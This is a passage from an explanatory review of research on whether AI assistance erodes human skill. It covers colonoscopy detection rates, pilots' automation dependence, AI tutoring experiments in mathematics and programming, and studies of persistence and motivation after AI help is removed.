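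A drop in attention therefore seems more plausible than a lost skill, if AI was the cause at all. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that clinicians become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without the tool. Romańczyk told Fortune (Rogelberg, 2025) that the result had surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offer a kinder interpretation, "skill reallocation". Doctors who can count on AI to spot growths may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. That would do no harm until the tool was off or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

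### Contrary evidence from Norway

A larger, later study did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, then 39.5%, then 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, but not between their patients, the less experienced group's results before and after AI hardly differed. AI therefore seems to have helped this group while they used it, with little lasting effect on their performance.

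The findings of the two studies could both be correct. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once the tool is removed. Their averages cover months of work after the removal, so they could also hide a brief decline that the doctors soon reversed with practice. A count of polyps of 5 mm or more would also not show a drop in detection of smaller adenomas.

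The Norwegian result is also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the last phase includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in that phase, one of them only 14. They were also all gaining experience over the two years, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Okumura and colleagues, who followed endoscopists for three years, likewise found that detection without AI held steady, and the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that study "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues caution that it has the same weakness, because doctors can improve for other reasons over three years.

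Sánchez's review found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI. The studies give some reason to think doctors can get worse at detection without AI while they are using it on other days, but little reason to think the loss is permanent.

### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with strong automation for far longer than doctors have. Casner and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away one automated system at a time. The pilots' manual flying skills had held up well. With both the autopilot and the flight director off, they strayed off course on only one of 48 assigned legs during arrival, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both off. They missed assigned speeds and altitudes somewhat more often than with the autopilot on, but these differences could be due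 to chance. This is milder than the decline in manual control that Bainbridge feared.

The pilots did much worse at the mental side of flying. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, 15 of the 16 correctly tuned the older radio navigation equipment, so they remembered how to use it. But seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must decide whether to abandon a landing, four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

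The researchers then secretly disabled the warnings for faulty instruments and introduced three faults. The pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong, but often did not investigate. When one altimeter gave a false reading, five pilots did not compare it with the others, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off, and half of them triggered it at least four times.

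Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56, where r is a correlation from −1 to 1) and triggered more stall warnings (r = 0.76). Mentally following what the automation is doing may help pilots keep their skills. Alternatively, inattentive people may fly worse with or without automation, and 16 pilots are too few to tell which explanation is right.

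The study also does not show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had given them the same tests earlier in their careers. But the split between manual and mental skills matches the 1971 experiment, and it suggests that practising hand-flying could leave pilots feeling competent while their mental skills, which fade faster, go unpractised.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

Whether AI improves work overall depends partly on how often people have to do without it. Suppose AI adds G points to performance when it is present, and its use costs D points when it is absent, both compared with performance before AI arrived. If a share s of the work is done without AI, the overall change is

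(1 − s) × G − s × D.

The overall change is negative once s, the share of work done without AI, exceeds G / (G + D). With G = 4 and D = 6, the break-even share is 40%. A hospital that does 20% of its work without AI gains 2 points overall, and one that does half of its work without AI loses 1 point. If AI is unavailable only during rare failures, say 1% of the time, the hospital gains 3.9 points, and the lost skill hardly affects the average.

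A trial that compares doctors with and without AI after they have become used to it measures G + D rather than G, because the unaided group has already lost D points. Using its result as G in the formula would therefore overstate the break-even share. If G + D is the 8.1 points from the colonoscopy trials and D is the 6 points from Poland, G is 2.1 and the break-even share is 26%. If the trials' doctors had lost no skill, G is 8.1 and the share is 57%. In the Polish figures, taken at face value, detection with AI was 3.1 points below the original unaided rate, so using the tool would lower performance whatever the share.

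The sum also gives every case equal weight. Bainbridge's operators took over in emergencies, where errors do more harm. If a point lost in unaided work matters three times as much as a point gained in aided work, the break-even share in the first example falls from 40% to 4 / (4 + 18), or about 18%.

The largest omission is probably the ability to notice the system's errors. A doctor who is out of practice catches fewer of them, so performance also falls on days with AI. If it falls by 2 points, G drops from 4 to 2 and the break-even share from 40% to 25%.

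Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine, asks whether losing a skill matters at all. In *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Rosenbluth reports Wachter's comparison with the stethoscope, which left doctors less able to examine the heart and lungs as their predecessors had. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad answers that AI needs long-term human supervision because its performance can worsen as the world changes from the data it learned from. Ahmad's point is persuasive where detecting that decline depends on a person's own skill. The loss of skill may matter less where a hospital can detect the decline by comparing the system's answers with later test results.

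### Scheduled unaided practice

The obvious remedy is to have people regularly work without the system. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly manually, for example when their workload is low. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off practice" for doctors, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without AI. An audit would have to cover a whole department, because reliably detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period.

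These proposals make sense, but there is little direct evidence for them. Van de Sande and colleagues cite no trial of practice with AI switched off. The Polish doctors in effect had such practice, because the tool was off for nearly half of their examinations in the second period, but their unaided detection still fell. If AI did cause the fall, days without it are not enough alone. In Casner and colleagues' tests, pilots who said they sometimes practised recognising faulty instruments did no better than other pilots, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

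Days without AI may not give doctors the feedback they need to maintain their skills. Bainbridge argued that people develop the knowledge needed for unusual situations only by using it and finding out whether it worked. On an ordinary day without AI, a doctor does not learn what she overlooked. She might learn more if she inspected a section of bowel unaided and then switched the AI on for a second look, though this would lengthen the examination and need testing.

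Practising on real patients also deprives them of the AI's help. Suppose again that G = 4 and D = 6, and that AI is unavoidably absent for 5% of the work. Without practice, the overall gain is 3.5 points. If the hospital sets aside another 10% of cases for unaided practice, and this completely prevents the loss of skill, the gain falls slightly to 0.85 × 4, or 3.4 points. In this example, practice increases the overall gain only if it takes up less than 7.5% of cases, unless it also helps doctors to catch the AI's errors.

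Simulators avoid this drawback, and Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based ones might maintain the mental skills that fade fastest. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately required a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended using them to teach general problem-solving strategies instead of set responses.

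## Learning with the answer always at hand

A beginner who learns with strong AI may never build the skills that an expert risks losing, and good results during practice can hide this from her and her teachers. Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does during practice, from learning, what they can still do later without help. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI can raise performance while unaided ability stays flat or falls, although the outcome depends heavily on how the interaction is designed.

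### Why effort in practice builds skill

In one problem from a Turkish high-school course, students have to find the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student has to work out that the given line has a slope of 2/3, recall that parallel lines have equal slopes, write the equation of the line with that slope through the point, and simplify it to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. Recalling each step makes it easier to recall next time. She may also make a mistake, such as reading the slope as 2 because that is the number in front of x. If someone corrects her, she learns to rearrange the equation before reading off the slope. A student who asks a chatbot for the answer can write down the same equation without doing any of this.

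The psychologist Robert Bjork calls obstacles of this kind "desirable difficulties", because they make practice slower or less successful but help people remember more later. Spreading practice over several days and mixing different types of problem have a similar effect. But the learner has to be able to overcome the difficulty. A student who has never learned what a slope is will probably learn more from a worked solution than from being stuck for half an hour.

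AI can help or harm learning. A student's total learning is the number of problems she works through multiplied by her average gain from each. AI can increase the number of problems by saving time, but it can either raise or lower the gain from each. Suppose she solves 10 problems an hour alone and gains 1 point of skill from each. With a chatbot that supplies the answers, she gets through 20 but gains only 0.3 points from each, so she learns 6 points instead of 10, even though her practice score is nearly perfect. If she tries each problem first and the chatbot then corrects her mistakes, she may get through only 9 but gain 1.3 points from each, for a total of 11.7 points.

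### An experiment in high-school mathematics

The problem about parallel lines comes from a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in PNAS in 2025. In the autumn term of 2023, they ran four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school, covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and exam scores both counted towards students' final grades.

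The school had already placed students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in how students practised. The control group used textbooks and notes. The second group also had a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and instructed to help the student solve the problem. The third group had a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints and never the full solution. The tutor's instructions also included the correct solution and the teachers' advice on common mistakes.

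| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-only tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The scores are out of 100, and the two AI groups' scores are the control group's averages plus the estimated effects. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. That 17% is only 5.4 points, because the control group's exam average was low. The standard deviation was 27.7, so the effect size (d) was −0.2, which is small. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is about 1 to 10 points, so the chatbot probably did some harm, but the amount is uncertain. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged.

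The students did not notice the difference between practising well and learning. Those with the plain chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not. Bastani and colleagues also report that both kinds of AI narrowed the gap between weak and strong students during practice, but that it returned in the exam.

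### What the difference between the two AI groups establishes

Both AI groups used the same model through the same chat window, so studying with AI on a laptop does not by itself explain the chatbot group's lower exam scores. The difference came from the model's instructions, which told the tutor to withhold answers and also gave it the correct solutions. When the researchers repeatedly asked the plain chatbot for answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its users may have done worse because they copied answers without thinking, or because they learned wrong methods.

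Bastani and colleagues argue that copying was the main cause. Where the chatbot tended to reason wrongly about a practice problem, its users scored lower on that problem, but there was no clear sign that they did worse on the matching exam problem, as they should have if they had learned the wrong method. The chatbot's arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students who read the working should have caught the slips more easily. The most common message to the plain chatbot was a request for the answer. Students with the tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly attempted the problems themselves or asked for help with a step.

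This evidence is persuasive but indirect, because the researchers did not randomly vary the chatbot's error rate. Testing a chatbot that always gave full and correct answers would have separated the two explanations. Current models would probably solve most of these problems correctly. Students would then see fewer wrong methods, but copying would be more rewarding, especially where practice counts towards a grade.

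The tutor avoided the harm, but students who had its individual help did no better in the exam than students with a textbook. The confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. These students' high practice scores partly reflect the help itself, since the tutor could suggest the next step and confirm a correct answer. The exam took place in the same session as the practice, so it doesn't show what either group would remember a month later. The benefits of difficult practice often appear only after a delay, so the exam may have understated the harm from copying.

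### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Experienced adults can also miss out on learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, and then took a quiz without AI.

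The quiz covered finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out writing code, partly because a programmer can easily fix a syntax error with an AI query or a web search. The quiz therefore mainly tested what a person needs to tell whether the AI's code is right, which answers the objection that nobody needs to know a library once AI can write the code for it.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin also state a difference of 17%, but they report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%. Their effect size is d = 0.74 (p = 0.01), close to the usual threshold for a large effect. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.39). AI did help people finish, as all 26 programmers who had it completed both tasks,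 while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The largest gap was in finding errors, probably because the programmers with AI had run into fewer of them. The median was one error with AI and three without it. Some of these errors were typing mistakes, from which programmers learned nothing about Trio. Others occurred when a programmer set up an operation but didn't tell the program to wait for it, and fixing those required understanding how Trio works.

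Anthropic adds that participants knew a quiz was coming but were encouraged to work as quickly as possible. They were paid a flat fee and had no reason to expect to use Trio again. Programmers under pressure at work may behave similarly, but someone who will need a library for the next year has more reason to learn it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

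| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find errors or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

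The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI, while the 12 in the top three rows averaged 33%. This difference doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers who would have scored well anyway. The group without AI also included strong and weak programmers, and its stronger half must have averaged more than 67%. The best result, 86%, comes from only two people.

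The recordings suggest that time spent on the task is not enough for learning. Some people typed out the assistant's code by hand, which took longer than pasting it, but they scored no better. Those who repeatedly asked the assistant to find their errors took the longest and learned the least.

An earlier experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no loss of learning. Beginners with an AI code generator made more progress and fewer errors than beginners without one. Once they lost access to the generator, they did about as well as the other group, and a week later they did slightly better, though this could be chance. After each stage of writing code with the generator, they had to modify code by hand, which may have made them study the generated code closely enough to learn from it.

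Records from ordinary practice cover far more people, though they are weaker evidence of cause. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. It treats a certain pattern of practice as a sign of AI use. This pattern was associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those who had reached two elite student competitions. Its explanation is that the competitions select people who use AI to supplement their practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute. Elite competitors may also be better at learning from any source, as Go professionals who study with superhuman programs seem to be.

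*PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily answer, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. The supervision matters because marks for unsupervised homework could have risen over the same period.

### What brain measurements can show

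In a smaller, widely publicised study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without any tools. The participants wore electroencephalography (EEG) sensors, which record electrical activity at the scalp. In a fourth session, 18 of them switched, either from ChatGPT to writing unaided or the reverse.

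During the first three sessions, the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. When people from this group wrote unaided in the fourth session, their connectivity was still reduced in some frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues call the downside of such reliance "cognitive debt".

Connectivity here means a statistical link between the signals at two electrodes. It can show that people's brains were doing something different while they wrote, but it does not measure what they learned. Someone who has a chatbot draft her essay is mostly reading and choosing, so her brain activity would probably differ from that of someone composing sentences. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out that weaker connectivity could also reflect shifts of attention,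 a change of strategy or lower motivation.

Stanković and colleagues' main criticism is that the study was too small. They calculate that it needed about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers accept a less strict standard of 80%, but the fourth session had only 18 people in two groups. The EEG analysis also involved up to 1,000 separate tests. If no real differences existed, about 50 of those tests would still meet the usual 5% threshold by chance, and they say it is unclear from the preprint how consistently the analysis was corrected for this.

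They also found inconsistencies in the preprint. It counts a connection as significant when it is stronger in one group than in another, so a low count does not show that a group's brain activity was weak overall. In one frequency band, the count is higher for the ChatGPT group than for the unaided group. According to the results section, people who switched from ChatGPT to unaided writing quoted their essays more accurately than those who switched the other way, but according to the discussion, they quoted them less accurately.

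The difficulty with quoting is easier to interpret, but it shows less than it seems to. People remember sentences less well when they did not write them, and they can forget an essay's wording but still understand its argument. The search-engine group quoted as well as the unaided group, which counts against the idea that people remember their work less well the more of it they hand to a tool.

The fourth session comes closest to testing whether ChatGPT left people worse at writing alone. But the people who switched to unaided writing were doing it for the first time in the study, while the unaided group had already done it three times, so the difference between the groups may be due only to practice. Kosmyna told Scientific American that the study could not show whether habitual chatbot use changes thinking in the long term, and in the *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* her team asks journalists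 not to use words such as "dumb" or "brain rot". The study justifies a larger trial, but adds little to the evidence from the mathematics and programming experiments.

### Trials in which AI tutoring helped

The best-known positive result comes from an undergraduate physics course at Harvard. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024), Kestin, Miller and colleagues reported that students learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in class, and in less time. The 194 students each had one lesson with the tutor and one in class, in consecutive weeks. The journal version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, appeared in 2025.

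The comparison was demanding because students in the class worked on problems together while an instructor gave feedback, rather than sitting through a traditional lecture. The broadcaster KQED reports that the tutor used the same activities and that Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for class. The tutor also had instructions to encourage students to think and try a problem before it revealed the answer. The AI therefore replaced the instructor, but students still had to do the exercises. They may have done better because each could get immediate feedback, which an instructor with a full classroom cannot offer.

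According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), the researchers think the advantage applies mainly when students get their first substantial introduction to challenging material, and they suggest using class time for more advanced problem-solving. The study covered only two lessons on two topics, so it cannot show whether the advantage would last until the end of a course or whether less highly selected students would benefit as much.

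A full solution can also teach people something if they want to learn from it. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those who received no help improved by 1.85%. The gains from ChatGPT's help did not differ significantly from the gains from help written by human tutors. Doing better than no help is easy, however, and does not show that AI help is better than a textbook or a teacher.

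Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County to a mathematics practice program with or without AI help, and tested them a week later. Some students also had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of those they attempted right. In the earlier formula, n fell, so they would learn more only if g rose by a larger proportion.

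After a week, students who had both the AI and the rule of three correct answers showed the clearest gains, but these were only marginally significant and came mostly on material from the first exercise that students had practised. The rule alone did not improve later scores. These results are much weaker than the Harvard ones, probably in part because the comparison group already had a good practice program and a week is long enough to forget.

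*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that AI's effect did not differ significantly by discipline, course length, type of learning task or model version. It may have included too few studies to detect such differences. But the result also suggests that a more capable model does not by itself improve learning. This fits the Turkish experiment, where the same model produced different results under different instructions.

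### Why the results differ

AI seems to harm learning when it takes over the steps that students will later have to do alone. The plain chatbot in Turkey could supply whole solutions to problems like those in the exam, and the programmers who delegated most ran into few of the errors they were later asked about. The Harvard tutor, by contrast, left the problem-solving to students. Microsoft's review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) warns that AI can hinder the development of higher-order thinking if students use it to skip the struggle needed to build skills.

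The students' prior knowledge may matter too. The students in Turkey were revising a topic a teacher had just explained, so they needed practice more than another explanation. Those at Harvard were meeting the topic for the first time, when explanations are most useful. The same student may benefit from seeing a full solution at the start of a course but be better off without one three weeks later.

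A test taken right after practice measures mostly short-term learning, even when people take it without AI. Only some of the experiments included a delayed test, and those found effects ranging from none to small gains. The clearest harm, among the Turkish students and the programmers, appeared on tests within the same session. It is still unclear how much of that loss would remain after months of further work, or how much it would grow if people relied on AI in the same way every day. Researchers also learn little about persistence from unaided tests unless they record when people give up.

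Students' incentives also affect the result. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. When asking for help cost less, they asked more often, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. They may have asked because they were already struggling, so this does not prove that asking caused the decline. But the study suggests that making help slightly harder to get, such as by requiring a written attempt first, could keep students from asking before they have tried.

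Such safeguards are easy to avoid outside an experiment. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and a staff member kept students with the hint-only tutor from opening other websites. At home, a student who is tired of hints can ask another chatbot for the answer. Shen and Tamkin mention that some AI companies now offer learning modes, but students have to choose to use them, and those who most want to avoid the work have the least reason to make that choice. Supervised exams without AI make copying homework answers a poor way to earn a grade, though they do not prevent it.

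## Giving up sooner once the help is gone

A student may leave an exam question blank because she cannot do it or because she does not think it is worth another five minutes. She loses the same marks either way, so her score does not show why she left it blank.

Someone who is free to give up will probably keep working on a problem as long as

q × V > c,

where q is her own estimate of the chance that another minute's work will solve it, V is what a solution is worth to her and c is how costly the minute feels. Suppose q is 0.3, V is 10 and c is 2. Another minute is worth 3 to her, so she continues. If the minute comes to feel twice as costly, she stops. She also stops if she loses confidence and lowers q to 0.15, even if she could in fact solve the problem. Using AI could therefore make people less persistent without making them less able.

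In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people could press "skip" but lost nothing by guessing, so a skip mostly meant that someone did not want to continue. If mistakes had cost money, cautious people would have had a good reason to skip even problems they had worked hard on. Liu and colleagues call this measure of persistence "independent of ability", which goes too far, because a person who has forgotten how to divide fractions is also more likely to skip.

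### Three experiments with fractions and reading

The 1,222 people in the three experiments took part online. In each experiment, one group began with an assistant running on GPT-5, which had the solution to every fraction problem and would give it to anyone who typed "answer?". These are the results for the last three problems, which everyone did without AI:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved with earlier AI | Solved by controls | Skipped with earlier AI | Skipped by controls |
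|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The uneven exclusions in the first experiment probably exaggerate the gap in skipping as well as the gap in solving, because weak participants are likely to skip more. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded similar shares of both groups. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples that the participants had already seen, so that both groups lost a sidebar before the test. The gap in skipping shrank from 9 percentage points to 3, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

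In the reading experiment, people read two short texts that disagreed about a topic and chose the best of four answers to a question about them. They did five such problems with either AI or a sidebar of general tips, then three with neither. Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. On the last three problems, about 20 of the AI group's 255 answers were skips, compared with two or three of the tips group's 249. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008), but it rests on a small number of skips.

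Liu and colleagues checked whether the results depended on who remained in each group. When they removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group in the reading experiment, its skip rate fell from 8% to 6%, but the difference from the control group remained significant. Those two people probably accounted for about a quarter of the group's skips. For the second fraction experiment, they looked only at people who had solved all three pretest problems, though the participant counts for this check do not quite add up. The AI group still solved fewer test problems (78% against 85%), but its skip rate was only slightly higher (7% against 5%, p = 0.47).

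The three effects on skipping are d = 0.27, 0.10 and 0.42. Their average, giving more weight to the larger experiments, is about 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.32. Without the first experiment, the average is 0.17. AI probably made people skip a little more.

Even that may be an overestimate, because the two groups received different instructions. In the second and third experiments, Liu and colleagues encouraged the AI group to use the AI and the control group to take their time working through the solutions. In the second, they also encouraged the control group to use pen and paper. Advice to take one's time could itself make people more persistent. The first experiment did not include this advice, but its exclusions were biased, so each of the three comparisons has a flaw that could favour the control group.

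The AI group's extra skipping also accounts for less than half of the gap in problems solved. In the first experiment, the control group attempted 89% of the test problems and solved 83% of those. If the AI group had skipped as rarely as the control group and solved the extra problems at that rate, it would have closed 7 or 8 points of the 17-point gap. The same calculation gives 2 or 3 points of 6 in the second experiment and about 6 of 13 in the third. The rest of the gap comes from wrong answers, which could come from careless work or weaker skill.

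The control group's extra practice probably explains part of the gap. In both fraction experiments, everyone had already seen the first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. Most of the control group had worked through it themselves, while many people with AI had presumably copied the answer.

### People who asked for the answer

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 189 people who had mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the test problems and solved 65%. The 82 who had asked for hints or clarifications skipped 5% and solved 76%, much like the control group. The 37 who said they had not used the assistant skipped 7% and solved 89%.

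Participants chose how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not be what makes people give up. People who dislike fractions may both ask for answers and skip problems. This kind of choice can affect the results a lot. The group that did not use the AI solved 12 percentage points more problems than the control group. The assistant is unlikely to have caused this, because most of them never messaged it. They were probably more able or more diligent to begin with. The control group still includes people like them, so the rest of the AI group is weaker on average than the control group.

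Liu and colleagues point out that the groups' pretest results did not differ significantly. But the pretest had only three easy problems, and two people who can both add fractions may still differ in how long they will work on a harder problem.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a similar pattern in puzzles from the board games Connect Four and Othello. People who explained their own reasoning to an assistant tended to do better on later puzzles without it (a correlation of 0.36), while those who asked directly for solutions tended to do worse (−0.22). Li and colleagues also stress that these correlations do not establish cause and effect.

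Researchers could test this by randomly varying how people use an assistant. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 704 people that comes close. It also used fraction problems, but the assistant gave only guidance unless people explicitly asked for the answer. After each problem, some participants received a short message about how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice. The message roughly halved the odds that they asked for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised their odds of solving a problem in the unaided test by about half (1.51). Both results only just met the usual threshold for significance, in a test that looked for a change in only one direction. The message may also have helped by reminding people to concentrate, whether or not they used the assistant less.

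Other participants received fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help. They used the assistant less, but did no better in the test.

Maier and colleagues did not find the harm that Liu and colleagues had reported. People who had practised with the ordinary assistant solved 62% of the test problems, and people without AI solved 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assistant group also rated their mental effort in the test slightly higher (7.77 against 7.57 on a nine-point scale). This gives no sign that they tried less, although people may also report more effort because they find the problems hard. These results do not refute the earlier finding. Maier and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of d = 0.30, so they could have missed one as small as the 0.20 effect on solving in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. Also, fewer than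 40% of the people with the ordinary assistant ever asked for a complete answer, and everyone with an assistant knew that an unaided test was coming.

### Less interest in the next task

AI may also affect how people feel about work they do without it. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with more than 3,500 people and published them in Scientific Reports in 2025. They also summarised the experiments in *Research*, an article that the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted. Participants did ordinary office tasks, such as drafting an email or brainstorming ideas. Some did the first task with generative AI and then a different one alone, while others did both tasks without help (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

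The AI improved the first piece of work. For example, performance reviews written with it were longer and more analytical. But when people then did a task without AI, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed about the same for people who had worked alone throughout.

These percentages do not show how large the effects were compared with ordinary differences between people. If motivation averaged 5 on a rating scale with a standard deviation of 1.4, a fall of 11% would be 0.55 points, or a Cohen's d of about −0.4. The ratings also do not measure persistence, since someone can find an email boring to write and still write it well.

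Wu and colleagues suggest that AI takes over the most demanding and interesting parts of a task, so people feel less in control and less connected to the work. That would explain low motivation during the task with AI. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) reports such a difference, with intrinsic motivation averaging 4.08 for creative work with AI and 4.93 without it. But Wu and colleagues' suggestion does not explain why motivation fell once people were working alone again, when they had the interesting parts back and said they felt more in control. It seems more likely that the second task felt dull because the first had been so easy.

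### Why people might stop trying

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, helps separate the possible causes. *Conceptualising Reflective Use* (2026) explains the theory's claim that people regulate their own behaviour better when they have autonomy (acting by choice), competence (feeling effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). The theory could also apply to people who become discouraged without ever using AI, but these experiments do not test that.

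Liu and colleagues' main explanation is that AI changes how long people expect a problem to take. After seeing answers appear in seconds, they find a minute of their own work harder to bear, so c rises. This effect could reinforce itself, since each request for an answer would make the next more attractive. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who asked for a complete answer and received no message about their use asked for another on the next problem about 70% of the time. However, people who find fractions hard would also ask repeatedly. Self-determination theory adds little here, because a person can become impatient without feeling less free, less competent or more alone.

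Doing any easier task first could have the same effect by contrast, even without AI. In the fraction experiments, the control group had just worked through three-step problems, and two of the three test problems had fewer steps, so the test may have felt like a relief. People who had copied answers went from almost no work to some. Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation well.

The AI group had also practised less, so the test may really have been harder for them. In terms of the theory, they lacked competence as well as the feeling of it. This is a good explanation for the wrong answers in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but not for the boredom in Wu and colleagues', where the second task was new to both groups.

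People might instead underestimate what they can do. Liu and colleagues suggest that someone who never struggles alone does not find out what she can do. Self-determination theory makes its clearest prediction about this case, which is that a person who feels less competent should be less motivated even if her skill is unchanged. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) argues that mastering something difficult through one's own effort is a primary source of motivation.

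The evidence for this is weak so far. When Maier and colleagues asked people to predict their test scores, the groups did not differ significantly in how accurate their predictions were. The Turkish students who practised with a plain chatbot did not realise that they had learned less. If AI makes people overconfident, they should persist longer, at least until they find the problem harder than they expected.

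Finally, people may have been annoyed to lose a useful tool. The blogger flyingpenguin, in *Skinner's AI*, calls the Liu result a demonstration of withdrawal. Participants knew that ChatGPT would be missing for some problems but not which ones, and the researchers decided when to remove it, which could have reduced participants' sense of autonomy. The control group also lost a sidebar, but it contained three worked examples they had already seen, which nobody would miss much. Maier and colleagues announced their test in advance and found no clear harm, which fits this explanation, but their assistant also gave away fewer answers. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study felt more in control when they worked alone, which is evidence against a loss of autonomy in that case, but they could still have missed the tool.

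These experiments provide little evidence about relatedness, because participants worked alone in every group. Relatedness may matter more in a classroom, where a student who asks a chatbot might otherwise have asked a friend.

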